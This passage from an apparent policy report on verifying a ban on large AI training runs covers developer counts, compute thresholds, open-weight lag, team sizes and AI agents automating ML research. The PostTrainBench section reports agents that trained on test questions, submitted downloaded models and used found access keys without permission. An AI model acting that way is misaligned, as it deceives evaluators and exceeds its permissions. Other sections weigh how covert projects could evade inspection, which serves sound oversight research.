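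| Score of the original GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 3 by March 2024, 9 by the end of 2024 | 12 in 3 countries by May 2026 |
| Score of GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 2 by the end of 2025 | 7 in 2 countries by April 2026 |

The compute row combines the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, with Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max probably crossed the line that September. The four countries are the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. All three rows are minimum counts. For example, the index has no score for Amazon's Nova Pro or Cohere's Command A.

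The scores are also uncertain by several points. If we used the slightly weaker GPT-4 of June 2023 as the line, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba would each have crossed it three to seven months earlier, but the total at the end of 2024 would still be nine.

### How the two kinds of line diverge

Better algorithms help developers cross a capability line but not a compute line, so we might expect more developers to have reached GPT-4's level than to have trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

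The totals don't show this. In the first year, more organisations crossed the compute line than matched GPT-4, because some could afford a training run of that size before they could build a model that good. Mistral Large, for example, used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2024 but scored only 121.

Later models needed much less compute to pass GPT-4's score. DeepSeek-V3 passed it in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of what GPT-4 had used. Microsoft's Phi-4 passed it the same month with 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about one twenty-third. Over the 21 months since GPT-4's release, these are falls of roughly threefold and sixfold a year. The first matches the cautious guess drawn earlier from the statistical estimates, and the second lies between that and the central guess of tenfold. Phi-4 is a small model, and its test scores may overstate its ability.

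Phi-4 also used slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A developer could therefore have matched the original GPT-4, at least on tests, without breaking the training ban.

Four of the twelve developers past GPT-4's level (DeepSeek, Microsoft, Moonshot and MiniMax) have no model with a published estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. An inspectorate that listed only developers above that line would have missed some of the strongest Chinese ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is so close to the line that nobody outside the company can be sure which side it is on.

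Developers caught up with GPT-5 much faster than with GPT-4. Seven had reached GPT-5's score within nine months, whereas no other developer's scored model had matched GPT-4 nine months after its release. But GPT-5 started with a smaller lead. When GPT-5 came out, xAI's Grok 4 was less than three points behind it, while Anthropic's Claude 2 was more than six points behind GPT-4 four months after GPT-4's release. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) missed GPT-5's score by less than a tenth of a point in April 2026 and has almost certainly passed it since.

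The number of developers past GPT-4's level grew quickly in 2024, reaching nine by the end of the year, but rose only to eleven by the end of 2025. This looks more like a fixed number of newcomers each year than the multiplication in the growth formula. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, because the count may miss recent newcomers. Matching a 2023 model is no longer news, and evaluators have little reason to test a small company's model that does so.

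The number of models above 10²³ FLOP, an older and lower line, better shows what happens once the frontier has moved on. Epoch AI counted two such models in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023 alone. By May 2025 there were at least 324, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The total roughly tripled every year. Only 156 of the 324 were notable enough for the database on which most forecasts rely, so a count of well-known models would have missed more than half.

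### Forecasts for fixed compute thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above a compute threshold by projecting the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI instead projects the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models each year, then draws models from the historical distribution of sizes.

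The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |

In Kumar and Manning's median case, developers release 22 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, which brings the total to 165. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030, with scenarios ranging from about 60 to about 500. The two forecasts use the same database, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

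So far the counts fit the forecasts. Epoch AI knew of 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025, plus 22 more that might be above the line. At that pace, the total at the end of 2025 would be close to the forecast of 45. Epoch AI's published estimates put Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 above 10²⁶ FLOP, so that count is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2025. Their method also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test because they had fitted it to data from those years.

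The forecasts for 2026 are much harder to check because Epoch AI's table has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2026 models that do have figures, such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are Chinese open-weight models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, because a newer model needs less compute for the same score, so the method overestimates its compute. For that reason Epoch AI declined to give a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

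Revisions to compute estimates can be large enough to move a model across a fixed line. Epoch AI raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which put the model above the 10²⁶ line. An agency deciding whether the rule covered GPT-4.5 would have needed the company's own records.

### A threshold that moves with the largest run

A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to meet this definition from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. From 2020 to 2023, between 7 and 19 models met it each year.

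The count stays stable because the threshold rises with developers' budgets. If developers keep dividing compute between large and small runs in the same way, the number of runs near the top will stay about the same. Epoch AI's median forecast is that this group will grow slowly, to 11 notable models a year by 2030.

This would keep an inspectorate's workload steady, but only by dropping older models. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months. A developer that repeated today's largest run a year and a half from now would fall outside the rule. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to watch whoever is furthest ahead, but it makes little sense if the concern is a dangerous capability, because a model that has it remains just as dangerous after someone else builds a stronger one.

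If a treaty halted large training runs, a relative threshold would also stop moving, because the largest run would stay the same size. The number of developers able to come within a factor of ten of that run would then grow, as it does for any fixed threshold.

### The lag of open-weight models

The number of organisations able to train a model past a capability line matters less once someone publishes the weights of such a model. Llama 3.1-405B was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4's score, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the first to pass GPT-5's score, in April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5's release.

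Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. An October 2025 estimate was three months. Four months may be an underestimate, since the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months.

Other measures vary:

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
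| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The first figure is from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and reports a maximum lag of 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3. The cyber figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The comparison of public and private tests is from *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks.

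The longer lag on private benchmarks is probably more accurate for a danger threshold, because developers can't easily tune models to secret questions. That lag is still less than a year. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

### Who has the chips

At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of all AI computing power and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Ownership is a poor guide to who can train a model, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a direct competitor.

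Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of what five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
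| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million that were probably operating. Under the assumptions used earlier for sixteen H100s, OpenAI's whole fleet could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 90 minutes.

The other 10 million H100-equivalents, outside the five developers, matter more for the number of newcomers. A thousand of them could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in just under four months, so in principle they could support some 10,000 such runs at once. But most are already used for other work, such as ranking social media posts or running existing models for customers. A newcomer has to outbid the current users, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

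The two largest buyers may also take a growing share of compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. But the compute left for everybody else would grow more than tenfold in the first two and a half years. Concentration on this scale would slow the growth in the number of organisations able to cross a capability line but would not stop it, especially if reaching the line takes less compute each year.

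### Organisations that could cross but haven't

All these counts include only models that a developer has released or announced. They would miss a company that trained a model for its own use or a government that trained one in secret. Epoch AI thinks the largest models usually become known eventually, but the ones an inspector worries about are the most likely to stay unknown.

Most organisations that could cross a line also never try. Renting chips for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $8.3 million at the rates used earlier, and a real project costs more. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably used two to four times as much compute, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Thousands of companies could spend that much, but only about 13 developers are known to have crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP line.

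A shortage of money doesn't explain why so few developers have passed GPT-4's level. Five of the twelve that have are Chinese, even though China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Most companies presumably don't need their own large model when they can rent or download one. Others may want one but lack the staff to build it, and a count of released models doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

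## Author lists and staff records: team size at different training scales

Whether a shortage of staff holds companies back depends on how many people a training run takes. Developers seldom publish that number, but many name their contributors in technical reports. The table below draws on counts from Scher and colleagues and from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), and adds the author lists of some smaller or older projects. Most compute figures for the larger models are from Epoch AI. Those for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 are the product of six, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

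| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January run | 2026 | under 10²⁰ | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | 6 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 25 |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | about 4 × 10²³ | 19 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | about 4 × 10²³ | nearly 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 168 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 199 |
| Qwen3 (largest model) | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 177 |
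| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 284 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 559 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 941 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | undisclosed | 1,135 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | undisclosed | 470 |

The lists get longer as training runs get bigger. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3 and had 11 times as many contributors, so each tenfold increase in compute came with nearly four times as many contributors. The three Chinese models fall between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in both compute and number of contributors.

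BLOOM has about twenty times as many authors as OPT-175B, although the two models are almost the same size and took roughly the same compute to train. OPT-175B came from a single team at Meta that was trying to replicate GPT-3. BLOOM came from BigScience, an open research workshop that credited people at many institutions for work on datasets, evaluation, ethics and much else. The difference in author counts therefore doesn't show that BLOOM needed twenty times as many people.

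The size of the company seems to matter less. Alibaba employs more than 100,000 people and Moonshot is a start-up, yet their author lists for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are almost the same length. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023. The list for GPT-4, released the next month, was equal to three-quarters of that number. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI was several times larger, but the list was only 1.7 times as long.

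A dozen models aren't enough to separate these influences properly, especially since the larger runs also tend to be more recent. Compute probably explains the broad trend, and customs about who gets credit explain much of the difference between models trained at a similar scale.

### From names to full-time workers

Many contributors spend only part of their time on a model. To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues assumed that each contributor to GPT-3 or GPT-4 worked between 5% and 80% of full time on it, with a median of 20%. At the median, GPT-3's 25 contributors equal 5 full-time people and GPT-4's 284 equal 57. For GPT-4, the 5% and 80% assumptions give a range of 14 to 227 full-time people.

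The people on Gemini's author list have different titles, so Cottier and colleagues could make different assumptions about how much time they spent on the model. They assumed about 1% for each of the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors", so nearly half the names on the list add up to about four full-time workers. Even so, the researchers suspect that their staff estimate for Gemini is too high.

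These percentages are educated guesses, since no company has published time records. But they show how misleading it would be to compare 941 names with 25.

### Work that grows with the number of chips

OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4 groups people by the work they did, and its pre-training section has separate headings for cluster scaling, distributed training, hardware correctness and "training run babysitting". A small training run needs very little of this work.

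Distributed training means splitting a model and its data across many chips. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores the weights, gradients and other running totals. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes before it has processed any text, which would fill the memory of more than 80 H100s. Developers use thousands more chips to finish in a reasonable time, and these must constantly exchange results, so one slow chip or overloaded cable can delay all of them.

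By contrast, a run of 10²² FLOP suits a model with about 9 billion parameters, which would fit into the memory of two H100s. A group with sixteen H100s could use standard software to split batches of text among the chips. The group would need someone who can configure that software, but not a team to write it.

The need for people to handle hardware failures also depends on scale. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. By 2024 Meta had automated most of this work. Llama 3.1-405B's training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, but needed significant manual intervention only three times.

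If interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would be interrupted about once every two days, and a cluster of sixteen about once every four months. A week-long run on sixteen chips would have about a 5% chance of being interrupted. Badly cooled or second-hand chips might fail more often, but anyone who saves a copy of the model every hour can restart the run from the last copy and lose at most about an hour of training.

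Low-precision arithmetic, which represents each number with fewer bits, saves more money in larger runs. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can at best halve the chip time, but rounding errors may spoil the training, so developers have traditionally needed specialists to make it work. Cottier and colleagues put the median cost of a researcher or engineer at $330,000 a year, including equity, which would buy 110,000 H100 hours at $3 each. Hiring a specialist for a year pays off only if the run would otherwise take at least 220,000 chip-hours, or about 19 months on sixteen chips. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours even with 8-bit training, so specialists there could easily have saved more than they cost.

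A small group without this skill could still complete the run, but it would take longer. The earlier estimate that sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in a week assumed 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take about two weeks.

Frontier companies also need people to obtain chips and build data centres, whereas a group training on two servers does not. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found 21 open roles at OpenAI related to designing its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was recruiting engineers to oversee data-centre design by outside firms and had three openings for lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts.

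ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a two-year frontier project that required OpenAI's machine-learning and systems teams to collaborate closely. In the OpenAI podcast that ZenML summarises, researcher Alex Paino guessed that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4. But they would have been using OpenAI's clusters, software and data, which hundreds of colleagues had helped to build.

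### Work that remains on a small machine

Other jobs depend more on the capability a developer wants than on the number of chips. Someone has to choose the training data at every scale, and public collections of filtered text help only if they cover the right subject. A group that wants a specialised capability may need experts to write or check examples. In March 2026, xAI had 27 open roles for work on human data, such as labelling examples, whereas its main competitors seem to outsource most of this work.

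A developer that only wants a model to predict text well can skip reinforcement-learning environments, and one training a model on mathematics or simple programming can use free ones. To train a model for long, realistic work, people have to build the environments and write reliable checks. Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds environments and manages outside vendors, and another that builds very realistic environments for long tasks. OpenAI was recruiting researchers to work on self-play and simulators.

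Post-training has become more important as developers have found ways to substitute it for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that, with reasoning techniques developed around September 2024, a model with $20 million of pre-training could match one with $200 million, each with about $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI doesn't conclude that the whole project became cheaper, because experiments now use more compute. The total number of staff may not fall either, because a training run a tenth the size needs fewer people to manage chips but perhaps more to design tasks and rewards.

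Evaluation also remains necessary. A company that sells a model has to test it for many uses and kinds of misuse. A covert group can skip most of those tests, but it still has to know whether the model can do the one thing the group wants. An automated test may be enough for a programming skill, but judging whether a model is good at research takes someone who is good at research, however few chips the training used.

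### What company headcounts include

Headcounts at AI companies are easy to look up, but they don't show how many people are needed to build a frontier model. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year. On 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016 and grew from 375 to 770 during 2023.

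Most of the recent hiring isn't for research. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, after large increases over the previous year. OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, with about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales.

If 12% of Anthropic's current employees were researchers, there would be about 640 of them. The true number could be very different, because job openings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it already employs, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Many of the engineers who keep training runs going may also fall outside the research category.

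Comparisons between companies are even harder. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind's headcount leaves out those salespeople, while OpenAI's includes its own. Epoch AI warns about this in its data on AI companies, and also notes that an AI division's headcount may omit people elsewhere in the company who work on AI. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates counts of whole companies, AI divisions, individual roles and contractors.

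Author lists can also overstate how many people have the skills to train a model. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 credits people for communications, contracts and finance, and DeepSeek's for V3 includes data annotators and business staff. Removing them would give a better count. But both author lists and headcounts omit people whose work was essential, such as those who maintain open-source training software, manufacture the chips or label data for an outside supplier. Cottier and colleagues also leave operations and data-centre workers out of their staff estimates.

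Some of those missing people would be useful witnesses for an inspector. A technician who maintains the cooling system can't train a language model, but may notice that a supposed weather-forecasting centre has bought ten thousand AI chips. A project that uses sixteen chips, free software and downloaded data has few such witnesses.

Scher and colleagues used six of the lists in the table, totalling 2,708 names, to estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They wanted to find people to interview, so it made sense to include anyone who might know something. But the lists greatly overstate how many people a covert group would need. They also miss some of the best candidates for interviews, since Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists.

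### When salaries cost more than chips

Salaries don't fall as compute gets cheaper, although the earlier illustration assumed that the whole cost of crossing a threshold would. Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for research and development staff, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Suppose that $35 million of the original $100 million goes on staff and the rest on compute. If the cost of compute falls 3.9-fold annually, the $65 million spent on compute drops to $1.1 million after three years. If the project still needs the same team, the total is about $36 million. With *a* = 1, the number of organisations able to pay then rises from 5 to only 14, compared with 297 if the whole $100 million were spent on compute.

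Cheaper compute widens access much more when it also makes specialists unnecessary, because the team can then shrink along with the training run. Ten people at $330,000 each for a year would cost $3.3 million, bringing the total to $4.4 million, which about 114 organisations could afford.

Salaries probably aren't a firm barrier, though. A large company can reassign existing employees, and a government can pay its staff less than Silicon Valley does. The Brown University students who reproduced GPT-2 needed a sponsor for the chips but didn't need salaries.

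### Team sizes at three scales

No source measures the smallest team that could complete a run at each scale, so the ranges below are inferences from the author lists, the estimates of full-time work and the jobs each scale requires. They assume experienced people who can use published methods and count full-time workers over the whole project.

| Training compute | Example of hardware | Inferred team size | Basis |
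|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Sixteen H100s for a week | 1–10 | One person for nanochat, two students and six authors for versions of GPT-2 |
| About 10²⁴ FLOP | A hundred H100s for four months | 10–50 | 19 authors for OPT-175B; a fifth of the lists for the three Chinese models gives 34–40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Thousands of H100s for weeks or months | 50–300 | 57 full-time people for GPT-4, with an upper estimate of 227; longer lists for Llama and Gemini |

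The lowest range is the best supported, although its examples all used well below 10²² FLOP. The middle range depends heavily on the assumption that contributors spend a fifth of their time on a model. The top range describes companies building a new frontier model, so a group reproducing an old one might need fewer people. Paino's guess of five to ten people for GPT-4 is far below the top range, but it applies only to a team with a frontier company's resources.

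If required compute falls tenfold a year, which is the central guess, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would move from the bottom row to the top row in three years. If it falls threefold a year, the capability would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by then, close to what OPT-175B used. In both cases, the team would shrink if newcomers could copy the better methods and data. If the saving depended on private data or unpublished practice environments, a newcomer would need fewer chips but would still have to find people to build the data or environments.

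## Tests and company data on AI agents doing the engineering

The team sizes estimated from author lists assume that people do all the engineering. AI agents now do some of it, and can run commands, read the results and try again for hours. If agents can do part of a training project, the project needs fewer people, and perhaps less skilled ones.

### Agents that post-train small models

The most direct public test is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). It gave each agent a base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, one H100, ten hours and internet access, but no code, data or settings. The agent had to find training examples, choose a method and hand in a trained model. The rules barred training on the test questions and substituting another model, and a second AI model checked for both. Each agent had 28 of these jobs, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7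 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent found a public dataset and wrote a training script that filtered out the test problems. Its first run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, then trained again on 30,000. The score rose from 0% to 37.3% in nine hours and twenty minutes, for $4.62 in model fees. An engineer paid $330,000 a year would cost about $1,500 for the same hours.

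The table shows overall scores, which give extra weight to benchmarks where companies' own post-training adds little. The November figures are from *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions.

| Who did the post-training | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | March 2026 | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
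| Claude Opus 4.8 | November 2026 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer software | November 2026 | 39.0% |
| The companies that made the models | March 2026 | 51.1% |

The best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions in March and 72% in November. The March result is less impressive than it looks, because the base models scored 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples. Much of the early gain probably came from the models learning what an answer should look like, but that can't explain the November scores.

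TrainExplorer starts from a library of over 300 research papers on data and training. One agent picks promising methods, and others propose, run and assess experiments, changing one component at a time to see what helped. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored only 31.7% with Anthropic's general-purpose coding software. The older GLM-4.7 gained even more from good tools. It did no better than the base models in March but reached 33.4% with ANDES, a program that helps agents create training data. Software that a beginner downloads can therefore contain part of an expert's know-how.

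The agents do best on narrow skills. TrainExplorer's models beat the official versions at calling software functions correctly (92% to 85%), but did worse on competition mathematics (11% to 29%) and creative writing (35% to 70%). Rank and colleagues point out that companies use thousands of chip-hours to make a model good at many things, while the agent has to improve only one. A covert group might also want a model that is good at only one thing. With sixteen H100s, it could run about 270 of these ten-hour jobs in a week if the agent's own model ran elsewhere.

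Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or handing in a finished model they had downloaded. Others used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A beginner who asked an agent to build a model with a dangerous capability might have trouble telling whether the model had it.

There is less evidence on pre-training. Karpathy's autoresearch experiments, which produced the latest nanochat record, and Recursive's speedrun record both involved very small models, so the agent could test an idea with little compute and compare results using a single number. They didn't test whether an agent can keep thousands of chips working for months, as a large pre-training run requires.

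### What the companies report

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was from 0 to 5.

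The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had used it to rate over sixty research tasks. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person only supervises, and at level 5 it works alone. Claude didn't reach level 5 on any of the tasks, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

Claude both did the work and produced the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. Even if the 26% figure is right, Anthropic wouldn't necessarily be able to do without 26% of its researchers, because someone still chooses and supervises those tasks.

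Anthropic also reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In May, by Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote just over 80% of merged code. These figures cover only code-writing, which is one part of research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies coding agents at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. People still have to review the code, and The Decoder reports that this review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

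OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the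 team includes other companies' models.

### Would an outsider get the same help?

Outsiders would probably not get all of the benefit that Anthropic gets from its agents. Anthropic's agents work for experienced researchers who can give them sensible tasks and notice bad results. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with something like 10,000 times more compute. An outsider with sixteen H100s has to split them between the agent and the experiments, unless it rents the agent from a company that could report it.

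Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. This suggests that at least some of the speedup depends on methods outsiders don't have yet.

But the outsider's job is easier if it only has to copy an old result. Open-weight models also lag the frontier by only a short time, so an agent that Anthropic finds useful today may have a downloadable equivalent next year. A 26% share at Anthropic could therefore overstate what a small group's agents can do now and understate what they could do by the time a treaty takes effect.

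*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects, including benchmark scores, researchers' use of time, headcount, and compute's share of research spending. Each can mislead. Benchmarks can show that full automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is, because real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than benchmark tasks. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI abilities relevant to R&D are becoming harder to measure. A falling headcount could be a sign of automation, but a company that automates half its research may keep all its staff and do twice as much research.

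For one of the 14, Chan and colleagues suggest experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, and that clearly state how skilled the people are. The results would come close to what a treaty inspector would want to know. If novices with agents did nearly as well as experts with the same agents, skill would no longer limit the capable workforce much. The company figures don't include that comparison.

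An Anthropic study of its coding agent offers some indirect evidence on whether agents enlarge the workforce able to do this engineering. It covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People did most of the planning and expertise still helped, but users from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. Training a language model is harder than most of those tasks.

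### Fewer people who could talk

Anthropic has described a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. A much smaller gain in output per person would weaken an inspectorate that relies on interviews and whistleblowers. If each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If agents reduce the team to 20, the chance falls to 18%, and with five people it is 5%.

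The real drop may be larger, because an organiser who needs only five people can pick the most loyal. But each of the five probably knows what the project is for, while many of the 200 might not.

Chan and colleagues note that agents' logs and written reasoning make their work easier to audit than people's, and that inspectors could watch agents continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. This helps at a declared company that keeps its logs, but a covert group can delete them. Even at Anthropic, people see very little of what the agents do. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and only about 50 go to human reviewers.

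### When skill stops limiting the workforce

In the earlier illustration with *a* = 1, 297 organisations could pay for a project after three years, but 20,000 trained people could staff only 100 projects. If agents cut the team to ten, all 297 could go ahead with fewer than 3,000 people in total. The capable workforce, as calculated with the formula, would shrink by 85% while the number of possible projects tripled.

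That would make inspectors' work harder, especially if the ten no longer had to be specialists. An inspectorate can keep a register of 20,000 people with experience of training large models, but it would struggle to identify some 3,000 people who might be directing agents among the millions who can program. Tracking where experienced researchers work would then miss many of the relevant projects, because inspectors could infer little from someone's employment history about what that person could build.

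The main reply is that good judgement remains scarce. Agents often stick with their first idea. On PostTrainBench, Anthropic's coding software running GLM-5.2 switched strategy 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer. Agents may also need someone to catch their cheating. But TrainExplorer improved its agents' choices by giving them published papers, and the models' own judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Lack of judgement is probably a bigger obstacle to advancing the frontier than to repeating something others have already described.

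Agents don't replace compute either. They still have to test their ideas, sometimes in large runs, but Scher points out that nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of compute slows research. Barnett is more worried, because a model that can automate research could find better algorithms through inference alone, without a large training run, and so lower the compute needed for the next model.

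If judgement stays scarce, treaty inspectors still have a limited group of people worth interviewing. If only compute stays scarce, that is a good argument for controlling chips, but interviews and employment records would add much less than they do now. Barnett would rather prevent anyone from training a model that can automate research, since a government that built one and then deleted it could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

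## Expert estimates of how many people could cross the line

Published estimates of how many people an inspectorate might want to interview range from about 150 to tens of millions. Scher and colleagues give the most explicit estimates in their notes to Article IX of the draft treaty, which covers verification of the research ban. They start with the few people who lead frontier projects and add broader groups until they include anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI.

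| Group | Estimate | How they arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, plus a remark in an interview |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, with an allowance for other companies |
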